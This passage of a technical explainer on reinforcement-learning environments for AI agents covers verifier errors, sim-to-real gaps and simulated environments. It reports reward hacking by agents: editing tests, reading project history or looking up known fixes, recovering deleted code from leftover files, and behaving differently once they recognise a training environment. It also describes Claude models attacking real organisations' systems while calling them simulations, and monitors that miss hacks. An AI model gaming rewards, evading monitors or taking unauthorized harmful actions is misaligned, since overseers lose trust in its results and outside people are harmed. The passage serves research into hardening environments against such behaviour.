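|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Multi-SWE included tasks that counted as solved before the agent had changed anything. In SWE-rebench-V2, the container images for entire programming languages were broken, and Prime Intellect also removed tests that gave inconsistent results.

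The headline total overstates the number of usable tasks. It counts all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, and some other collections had not yet been validated. The tests also don't check difficulty, which depends on the model. OpenSWE contributes 36,884 tasks to the total, and Du and colleagues kept 2,699 out of the same number.

### A common interface

Each collection starts and scores tasks in its own way, so connecting it to a new training system takes work. OpenEnv, an open-source project, defines a small set of commands that any environment can support. The training software calls `reset()` to start an attempt and `step()` to submit an action. Each step returns an observation, a reward and a signal showing whether the attempt has ended. A third command, `state()`, returns the environment's current state.

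In OpenEnv's version of the word game Wordle, `reset()` starts a game with a hidden five-letter word. Each `step()` submits a guess and returns which letters are right, and the game ends after a correct guess or six attempts. A calendar environment would accept different actions through the same commands. Some environments also describe their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents outside training use them.

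The interface standardizes how an environment delivers a reward, but the developer still has to choose a good reward. The introductory example in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* simply bases the reward on the text's length.

Failures in the scoring software can also corrupt the reward. One of OpenEnv's maintainers trained a model to paint by writing code, and found that the environment returned a reward of zero whenever the image took too long to render or the scorer was unavailable. If three attempts in a group score 1 and a fourth gets 0 for this reason, the fourth has an advantage of −0.75, although its painting may have been just as good. The maintainer changed the environment to return no score in such cases and left those attempts out of the group.

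### How verifiers go wrong

A verifier can pass a wrong result or fail a correct one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect results that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct results that it rejects. If these rates are $u$ and $v$, a correct attempt earns an average reward of $1-v$ and an incorrect one earns $u$. The difference between them is

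$$J = 1 - u - v$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that random errors multiply the learning signal by $J$ when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. With $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.2$, for example, the signal has 70% of its full strength. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, training makes the model worse.

Even a low false-positive rate matters on hard tasks. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct attempts and 10% of incorrect ones, then 4% of all attempts are correct and rewarded, while 9.5% are incorrect and rewarded. About 70% of the rewarded attempts are therefore wrong. The average update still points in the right direction, because random errors favour no particular behaviour, but finding that direction takes more attempts.

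The table gives measured errors for several kinds of verifier. The figure for unit tests rejecting correct solutions comes from OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. The final-state figures come from Abrich's *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), and the rest from Gupta and Joshi. The studies used different tasks and methods, so the figures can't be used to rank the verifiers.

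| Verifier | Wrong results passed | Correct results failed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | An attacker found a wrong fix that passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks | At least 59.4% of audited SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that did this |
| Check of final state | 6 of 15 AppWorld runs with a harmful repeated action; 36 of 36 WorkArena runs with an extra field filled in | None of the reference solutions |
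| Rubric applied by a weak model | 10.3% in medicine, 19.8% in science | 6.8% in medicine, 4.4% in science |
| Rules that match an answer | Very few in mathematics (at least 99% of accepted answers were right) | 7% to 14% in mathematics, 42% to 65% in general science |
| Reward model for mathematics (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Unit tests can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. A test for the date bug might require one particular error message, so an equally good fix with different wording would fail. Prime Intellect notes that running the reference solution can't reveal this problem, because that solution passes its own tests. OpenAI's 59.4% figure covers only the tasks it audited, which were the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, but at least 16% of all the tasks therefore had tests with this problem.

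OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated review judged 200 of its 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, instructions that left out requirements, and tests that missed incomplete work. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Both benchmarks are for evaluation, but their tasks come from repository histories, as many training tasks do.

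A check of the *final state* examines what the agent left behind, such as database records. Abrich tested two such verifiers by altering correct runs. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to three coworkers. A run that sent one request twice still passed, because the verifier checked that each coworker had a request but didn't count the requests. When WorkArena's verifier ran once, after the agent submitted a form, it missed every extra field the agent had filled in.

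Both verifiers rejected every run in which missing work or a wrong value made the result incorrect. Nine WorkArena runs passed despite omitting a field, because the field's default value was already correct. This contrast partly reflects the method, because Abrich read the verifiers' code before designing the changes. The experiment shows that the loopholes exist but doesn't measure how often agents would use them. Three published training methods calculate their rewards from AppWorld tests that have the payment loophole. They would give full reward to the run with the duplicate request, so training would not discourage the mistake.

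A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a language model applies to the result. It can cover qualities that are hard to test, such as whether an explanation is clear. But Gupta and Joshi report that some judge models accept an answer containing only a colon, and that a model in training can discover such weaknesses. In one experiment, 94% of the model's answers became the same stock opening phrase. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine strong judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

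Other verifiers score the agent's text without running anything. For search and mathematics, a program can compare the agent's answer with a known one. This check rarely accepts a wrong answer but may reject a correct one in an unexpected format, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". A trained model can also predict from the text whether an answer or a piece of code is correct. R2E-Gym combines such a model with ordinary tests to choose the best of several finished attempts.

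Cursor also gives feedback on individual steps, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final score. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and calculates how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the reminder.

### When errors matter most

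Whether a model can learn to trigger a verifier's errors matters more to training than how common those errors are. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on simple arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier, because the model could earn the reward just by writing that word.

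Weak unit tests don't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that look like honest attempts and happen to pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, these errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on accuracy in held-out tests, and they didn't become more common over 800 updates. This is probably because the wrong programs shared no trick that the model could learn.

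These results come mostly from mathematics and short programs. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect training on long agent tasks, where the agent has many more ways to influence its score.

### Whether good tests prevent reward hacking

A model can game a reward based on executing code even if the tests are well written, though *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes such rewards as "cheap, objective, and hard to game". In some feature-deletion tasks, Composer 2.5 found leftover files from before the deletion and used them to recover information about the missing code. Even if the tests were correct and the rebuilt feature worked, the model would have earned its reward by recovering an answer instead of working one out. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the problem was the files left in the starting state.

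OpenEnv's drawing experiment shows a different problem. Hugging Face's *Pelican SVG Environment* asks a model to write code for a picture of an animal riding a vehicle, by default a pelican on a bicycle. The model never sees the picture. Seven geometric checks look for features such as two wheels of similar size with something joining them, and a vision model can judge whether the picture shows the right subject. In two training runs, a model with 1.7 billion parameters received rewards from the geometric checks alone. The researchers then scored 24 new drawings from each trained model, this time with the vision model as well:

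| | Geometric score | Vision model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.374 | 0.005 |
| After training, first run | 0.619 | 0.008 |
| After training, second run | 0.643 | 0.014 |

The model had learned to write valid drawing code and arrange shapes like a bicycle, but not to draw a pelican. Two circles, a bar and a blob above them are enough to get a perfect geometric score. The model met the reward's criteria without evading any checks, so the problem was that the reward was incomplete.

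Adding the vision model to the reward didn't help. After that run, the geometric score was 0.321 and the vision model's score was 0.002. The small model's drawings almost always got zero from the vision model, so that part of the reward was the same for nearly every attempt in a group and gave no training signal. Drawings from much stronger models scored above zero in 138 of 139 cases. A reward that describes the goal better can therefore still fail to train a model that never scores above zero on it.

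The geometric checks had also rejected some correct drawings. For example, if the rider was bigger than the wheels, the software could mistake the rider for a wheel. This error didn't show in the average scores, but it was obvious once the developers looked at the low-scoring pictures.

The stronger claim is therefore wrong. Good tests make it harder to pass with a wrong result, but they don't show how the agent obtained a right one, and they cover only the part of the goal that somebody turned into a test. Even in formal mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

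### How often hacking occurs and whether it spreads

Du and colleagues found that, before they added defences, agents read the project's history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. Agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) instead measures how many tasks allow cheating. Strong models that were trying to cheat could do it on 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks.

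Rates can be much higher when the agent has access to the internet and the project's full history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used a model to review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. In 63% of its successful attempts, it had looked up the known fix. Jain, who works at Cursor, then blocked both sources:

| Model | Normal access | Restricted access |
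|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. Opus 4.8's score fell by much less than one might expect from the 63%, so it could have solved many of the tasks without looking up the answer. These results come from evaluation, but in training each successful lookup would also earn a reward, which would encourage the model to look for answers even when it could do the work.

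*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) studied how reward hacking starts and spreads. Models solved number puzzles in an environment where they could tamper with the tests, while a separate check measured whether the answers were mathematically correct. When as little as 1% of the supervised examples contained hacking, models could learn it, and it returned during reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to tasks outside the original domain.

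In what appears to be the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that only two of six models began hacking within 100 updates after seeing such examples. Two of eight models that had not seen any also learned to hack. At its peak, hacking occurred in 80% to 90% of attempts. The spread of hacking to new kinds of task is also a narrower finding than a spread to other misconduct, such as deceiving users.

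### Repairs

Many defences limit what the agent can reach. Prime Intellect keeps tests, expected results and scoring programs out of the sandbox until the attempt ends. Du and colleagues also reduce the project's history to a single entry during the attempt, undo any changes to test files and limit network access. Amazon scores attempts in a separate sandbox, which gives further protection. Prime Intellect plans to do the same because its own agents have exploited whatever remained within reach.

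Developers can also add the missing check to a verifier. Abrich required the number of new payment requests to match the number of coworkers who owed money, and made a similar change for a task that involved adding songs to a music player's queue. The new checks rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct ones. Such repairs need testing too, because in one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

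An automated method searches for loopholes before training begins. One model, the hacker, tries to earn the reward without doing the task, and another, the fixer, repairs the environment. In the version that *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes, the hacker can read the verifier's code but not change it. A third model confirms that a successful attack was cheating, and the system accepts a repair only after validating it. The hacker then attacks the repaired version. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports that this process cut the success rate of known attacks on Terminal Bench from 50% to 39%. For attacks by models that received no hints, the rate fell from 39% to 17%, and models that did the tasks as intended performed as well as before.

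Because some loopholes remain, developers also monitor the attempts during training. Cursor used monitoring agents to find Composer 2.5's workarounds. But such monitors can miss a lot. In a test described by Gupta and Joshi, which used artificial examples of hacking by coding agents, a language model's detection score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1 when it could compare ten attempts at once. For hacks that were visible only from the meaning of the code, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4.

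## How training environments differ from real use

Even a reward without loopholes measures success only in the environment where training takes place. An agent that has learned to fix date bugs in a sandbox will later work on someone's own computer, with different tools, vaguer instructions and services that sometimes fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply a definition from earlier work on reinforcement learning to the resulting loss:

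$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\psi_s$ is its score in simulation, and $\psi_r$ is its score in reality by the same measure. "Simulation" covers any constructed training environment, including a sandbox with real software. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks in training and 55% in use has a gap of 15 points. An agent can perform poorly and still have no gap, for example if it scores 20% in both settings.

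The gap between training and real use is hard to measure because a user's request usually doesn't come with a test suite, as a training task does. A developer may have only indirect signs of whether the work succeeded.

A gap can arise because the environment, although it drops out of the policy gradient, still determines which situations the model practises in. Deployment keeps the policy and replaces the environment. Liu and colleagues divide the possible differences into four sources:

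| Source | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (what the agent reads) | Clear requests in English | Typos, or a language that was rare in training |
| Actions (what it can do) | A few distinct tools | Tools that overlap or share a name |
| Transitions (what an action leads to) | Tools that work at once | Timeouts and partial failures |
| Rewards (what counts as success) | A correct result | A correct result at an acceptable cost and speed |

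The last row matters when the training reward doesn't penalize cost or delay. An agent that calls a paid search service 200 times then gets the same reward as one that finds the same answer in two calls.

### Sensitivity to changed inputs

Language provides a simple example of a difference in observations. Suppose a user asks in Chinese for the weather in Beijing. The agent chooses the right tool but fills in the city's name in Chinese characters, and the tool accepts only English names. The agent has understood the request, but the call fails. Liu and colleagues give error rates from *Lost in Execution*, a 2026 study of this problem by Luo and colleagues:

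| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although models have far less Igbo text to learn from. This may be because Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so the tool more often accepts a name copied from the request.

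These figures measure sensitivity to a changed input, not the difference between simulation and deployment, because every column comes from a benchmark. The effect in real use would depend on the share of requests in each language. If a tenth were in Chinese and the rest in English, and nothing else changed, GPT-5's error rate would rise from 13.5% to 15%.

Fixing this weakness may not require reinforcement learning. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026), supervised training on examples removed much of it, and GRPO improved on this only slightly. Agents also have trouble when tool descriptions are in several languages. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the average success rate fell from 0.68 with English descriptions to 0.55 with a mixture of five languages, and most of the fall came with the first added language.

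*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) tested all four sources on the same models. It altered 199 short tool-calling tasks in 22 ways, based on reported software failures and earlier studies, and measured how much accuracy 21 models lost. Typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Extra tools with the same name or a similar function usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. When the first tool call returned an error such as a timeout, and the model had to recover on its next turn, accuracy fell by an average of about 30 points.

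Misleading information about the tools lowered scores the most, by about 40 points. For example, a wrong tool might have a name ending in "_Fast" or "_Budget" while its description listed a higher cost, and models often relied on the name. The researchers count this as a reward difference because users care about cost and speed. But they changed only the text that the model reads and scored the answers as before, so this could equally count as a difference in observations.

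*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) found that altered tool results were the main weakness of the seven models it tested. Zhou and colleagues' changes to observations affected only the request and the tool descriptions, so the small loss from typos and rewording doesn't show that changes to observations are harmless in general.

Size alone did not solve these problems. In one model family, misleading tool information lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's score by 51 points and the 8-billion-parameter version's by 43. The largest open model in the study had 32 billion parameters and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

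### Harness mismatch

The harness determines which tools the agent has, what they return, and what carries over from one step to the next. An agent can come to depend on these details. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) isolates one of them using agents that act by writing short Python programs. The interpreter either keeps variables from one program to the next (persistent) or erases them (stateless). Progress on the task is kept in both cases.

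In the main task, the agent inspects 40 to 65 items with hidden properties and chooses the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on recordings made with the persistent interpreter and another on recordings made with the stateless one. They then tested both copies with both interpreters, and varied how many tool calls a single program could make. The scores are shares of the best possible value, averaged over 25 tasks:

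| Trained with | Tested with | Up to 80 calls | Up to 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the same mismatch did much more harm with 25 calls than with 80. With 80 calls, the agent could inspect every item in one program, so it rebuilt its lost notes when it needed them. It kept most of its score but used 4.4 times as many tokens as in the matched test. With 25 calls, the program stopped partway through the list, the notes were lost, and the next program started again from the beginning. The agent averaged 681 inspections per task but saw only about 26 different items.

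The agent failed even though its instructions stated which interpreter it had. The last row is also surprising, because the agent trained without a persistent interpreter did worse when it got one, even though a persistent interpreter is more convenient. These agents learned from recordings, so the experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning creates the same dependence. It could, since reinforcement learning reinforces whatever works in the training harness.

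In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding model with reinforcement learning and tested which aids the agent still needed afterwards. In the training method, called HarnessAdapt-RL, other models supply written advice on individual tasks, explaining which repair strategy applies and why. They also supply a growing set of tools and automatic reminders, such as a tool that runs the relevant tests when the agent prepares its final changes.

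A model trained with the advice still did better when tested without it, averaging 38.3% on three sets of coding tasks, compared with 35.3% for a model trained by ordinary GRPO. Hints that nearly gave away the answer raised success during training, but a model trained with them averaged only 32.7% when tested without them. These hints let the model skip steps such as finding the faulty code, which made its training attempts 41% shorter than under ordinary GRPO, but it had to do those steps alone in the test.

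The tools were harder to remove. The table shows scores without and then with the final set of tools and reminders:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without them | 52.2% → 54.2% | 28.0% → 33.3% | 34.6% → 36.9% |
| Trained with them | 52.8% → 57.6% | 29.6% → 37.3% | 35.0% → 39.7% |

Without the tools, the second model scored 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points lower. The tools also helped the first model, which had never practised with them, so on average more than half of this drop would have occurred without any mismatch between training and use. The other 2.4 to 2.8 points come from the second model's practice with the tools. The two models scored about the same without the tools, so training with them had not left the second model unable to work without them. Each model was trained only once, so a repeat could change these differences.

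Developers can avoid much of the mismatch by training models in the harness that users will have. Some of Cursor's tools, such as searching code by meaning, rely on services outside the sandbox. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor therefore runs a separate copy of its production backend for training, so the model can use the real tools without affecting customers. Cursor tests partly trained models with a fixed version of the production backend and editor.

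Cursor also makes its training environment differ from production on purpose. Some training tools check their inputs more strictly, to make the model more precise, and some tools are missing. Stricter checks seem safe because production then accepts everything that training accepted, though May and colleagues' last row shows that an easier environment doesn't always help.

A developer without its own editor can use other companies' harnesses, as the Chinese company Kuaishou did for its coding model KAT-Coder. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that research harnesses record one continuous conversation with a limited set of tools, while production harnesses may offer dozens of tools, shorten the conversation when it gets too long, and switch between planning and coding. Kuaishou ran early versions of its model in products such as Claude Code and Cline and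 used the recordings for supervised training. It excluded failed tool calls from the learning signal and split the recordings wherever the harness had shortened the conversation. The report does not measure how much training on these recordings contributed.

### Smaller and clearer tasks

A faithful harness doesn't help if the tasks themselves are unlike real work. Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' actual sessions with coding agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares these tasks with two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual:

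| | CursorBench | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed in the reference solution | 181 | 7 to 10 |
| Median length of the task description | 390 characters | 1,185 to 3,055 characters |

The real tasks therefore needed about twenty times as much change, though their descriptions were at most a third as long. In one example, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent gets this short message, a piece of code and access to production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The code looks correct because the fault is in a build tool, which translates the code wrongly so that an error from the first attempt survives into the later ones.

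Short descriptions allow more solutions, so a fixed test suite is more likely to reject a good one. CursorBench also measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with the user. Cursor updates the tasks as its engineers give agents larger jobs, and the typical task in the third version was more than twice as large as in the first.

Many training collections share the limits of the public benchmarks. For example, R2E-Gym's cap of 100 changed lines would exclude a CursorBench task of typical size. But CursorBench is also a biased sample of real use, because its tasks come from one software company's engineers, and a student or an accountant would ask for different things.

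### Recognizing an artificial environment

An agent may also behave differently in training because it recognizes that the environment is artificial. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a training environment. He says they then try tricks that might earn a higher reward, and behave differently in production. He gives this as a reason to make the training environment as similar as possible to a user's computer.

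Cassano gives no rates or examples, so the interview shows only that Cursor's researchers have seen this happen. If it is common, the training score includes successes that the agent would not repeat in real use, and the updates reinforce the tricks.

The opposite error is to mistake a real environment for an artificial one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

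In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. In another case, an internal research model spent a long time testing the connection and concluded that it had reached a complete replica of the internet. It stopped its attack when it realized its mistake.

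Misreading the environment doesn't explain all four cases. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Even for Mythos 5, the stated belief that it was in a simulation may not have driven its behaviour. When the investigators edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

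Anthropic found no single root cause and does not claim to have established that training in simulations is responsible. It says only that its models "may be biased" towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated, which was true. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution impossible. The behaviour became less common as training went on, which is evidence that the rewards were not steadily encouraging it.

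Training can reduce the problem even if its origin is unknown. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through training and continued training it with extra environments that teach appropriate limits. In some of these, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns its reward only by accepting this. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

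Tests of this behaviour face the same difficulty as training. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every such run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so the test can't show how often these models would do this to a real target. A test with a real connection can, but it risks affecting people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in one evaluation, and Mythos 5's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

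### Domain randomization

Robotics researchers have long faced similar problems, because no simulator reproduces a real robot's cameras, motors and surroundings exactly. One of their remedies is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator during training instead of trying to make it perfect. If $\xi$ stands for the environment's settings and $P$ for the distribution they come from, training maximizes

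$$J_{\text{DR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\theta,\xi}}[R(\tau)]\right]$$

This is the original objective, averaged over many versions of the environment. For a robot, $\xi$ might include friction, weight, lighting and sensor noise. A policy that works across a wide range of settings is more likely to work in reality, provided the real settings fall within or near that range.

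Josh Tobin and colleagues used the method in 2017 to transfer neural networks from simulation to the real world. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) cites that paper and a 2018 project on handling objects with a robot hand. Later versions of the method adjusted the settings during training. A 2019 project that taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube widened the range of settings as the policy improved. Another group used real trials to choose more realistic settings.

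Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to tool-using agents. They altered the requests, tool lists and tool descriptions in about 4,000 training tasks, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on them with GRPO. They deliberately left out tool failures, to see whether the training would help with a problem that the model had never met. The table compares accuracy for models that started from the same base:

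| Training | Unaltered tasks | Misleading tool information | First tool call fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Supervised, unaltered tasks | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered tasks | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Compared with reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks, the variation reduced the loss from misleading information by 26% and the loss from failed calls by 27%, with no drop in accuracy on unaltered tasks. The improvement with failed calls came from the model giving up less often after an error. Such cases fell from 380 to about 240, although wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462.

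The improvement over the base model is smaller, because the base model already recovered from 37.1% of failed calls. Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks seems to have weakened this ability slightly, so part of the gain from randomization may only make up for that loss. Supervised training on unaltered tasks, shown in the second row, left the model almost unable to recover.

Randomization also depends on choosing the right things to vary. The model's test on misleading tool information used the same kinds of alteration as its training. When the researchers left those kinds out of training and varied only the requests and tool lists, accuracy on that test was 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when an equally large training set included them. Some weaknesses did not improve, and extra tools with the same or a similar function lowered the model's score by about 15 points with or without randomized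 training.

Timeouts and tool names are also among the easier things to vary, since a program can produce a thousand kinds of error message more easily than a thousand believable users. Zhou and colleagues' tasks also need only one correct call, whereas a coding agent may make hundreds, and an early error can affect everything that follows. They did not test an agent in actual use, so the 27% is a share of the loss on a benchmark, and the reduction in the true sim-to-real gap could be larger or smaller.

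## Environments simulated by a language model

With a language world model, developers can train an agent without building the environment, whereas domain randomization alters an existing environment.

Suppose the agent with the date bug edits the parser and runs the program with 29 February as the date of birth. In a sandbox, the computer executes the code and prints the result. A language world model instead receives a description of the initial state (the files and installed software), the record of earlier actions and observations, and the new command. It then writes the text that it expects the terminal to show. No code runs, so if the edit is wrong, the world model has to work out from the code that the program will still crash, and write the right error message. In symbols,

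$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\phi(c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t})$$

where $f_\phi$ is the world model, $c$ is its prompt, including the initial state, and $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are the observations and actions so far. The hat on $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ marks the next observation as a prediction.

The policy gradient stays the same, but the update now raises the average reward in the simulated environment. This helps in the real environment only to the extent that the simulation matches it.

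Some predictions need careful reasoning. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent ran a command that counts the bytes in a file whose contents had appeared several turns earlier. The world model counted the characters one by one, including the line breaks, and reached the correct answer of 53.

Small errors add up over a long attempt. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports single-step accuracy of about 99% for world models of structured text environments such as ALFWorld. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 30-step attempt would contain at least one error about 26% of the time. Web pages are harder to simulate because a page can run to thousands of tokens. A click changes only a few elements, so some web simulators predict only what changes.

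### From Dyna to language agents

Training agents on simulated experience is a much older idea than language models. Richard Sutton's Dyna, described in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), learns a model of the world from real steps, takes simulated steps inside that model, and applies the same learning rule to both.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna on a maze of 54 squares. An agent that took 100 imagined steps for every real one generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, each of the first trips taught the agent only one more step of the route.

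After the agents had learned the maze, Sutton changed it. When he blocked the short path, one version of Dyna earned almost no further reward, while two others found the way round after about 800 steps. When he opened a shortcut instead, the only version to find it was one that received a bonus for retrying actions it had not taken for a long time. The others kept to the long route because their models contained no better one.

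Language agents need a richer model, because a web shop has far more possible states than a maze. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) describes DreamGym, a system from Meta. In DreamGym, an 8-billion-parameter language model, trained on recorded attempts, explains the effect of an action and then predicts the next state and the reward. This simulator works with simplified text, such as a list of products instead of a page's full code, and looks up similar past steps before each prediction. It also writes variations of the tasks on which the agent's success rate is closest to 50%.

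The table shows success rates for one 8-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO. WebShop is an online shop built for research, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request.

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
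| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

DreamGym is most convincing as a warm-up before training in the real environment. Its tests covered three agents and two learning rules on WebShop and ALFWorld, for twelve comparisons in all. Training in the simulator alone did worse than training in the original environment in ten of them. With 5,000 real steps added, simulator training did better in nine.

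On WebArena, the paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but its detailed results range from 9.1% to 14.5% for agents trained only in the simulator, compared with 4.8% to 7.3% for agents trained on the original sites. The zero in the table also leaves out the recordings of real attempts used to train the simulator.

Simia-RL, introduced in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), skips this training step. OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the environment and also judges whether the agent succeeded. Its prompt contains the tool descriptions, the reply format, the history and one example of a complete attempt. If the agent looks up a customer, the simulator generates a made-up but plausible email address, date of birth and payment card.

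Li, Inan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks that involve one application and tested it on tasks with two or three. After supervised training alone, it scored 57.8% on two-application tasks and 27.3% on three-application tasks. Reinforcement learning in the executable environment raised these scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, and in the simulated environment to 64.7% and 34.5%.

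The researchers attribute this result to the simulator's more informative error messages. The executable environment returned the same short message after every failure, whereas o4-mini's messages gave a specific reason, such as a meeting overlapping with the lunch break. Developers could add such messages to the real software too, so the result isn't strong evidence for simulation itself. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where another model plays the customer, training in simulation raised two models' scores by only 1.7 and 2.7 points.

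### How Qwen-AgentWorld learned to simulate

Each of DreamGym's simulators covers one environment, and Simia-RL uses a general-purpose model. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released a model trained specifically to simulate many environments, in versions with 35 and 397 billion parameters. It covers terminals, software engineering, tool calls through MCP, web search, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. It represents screens as structured text, not images.

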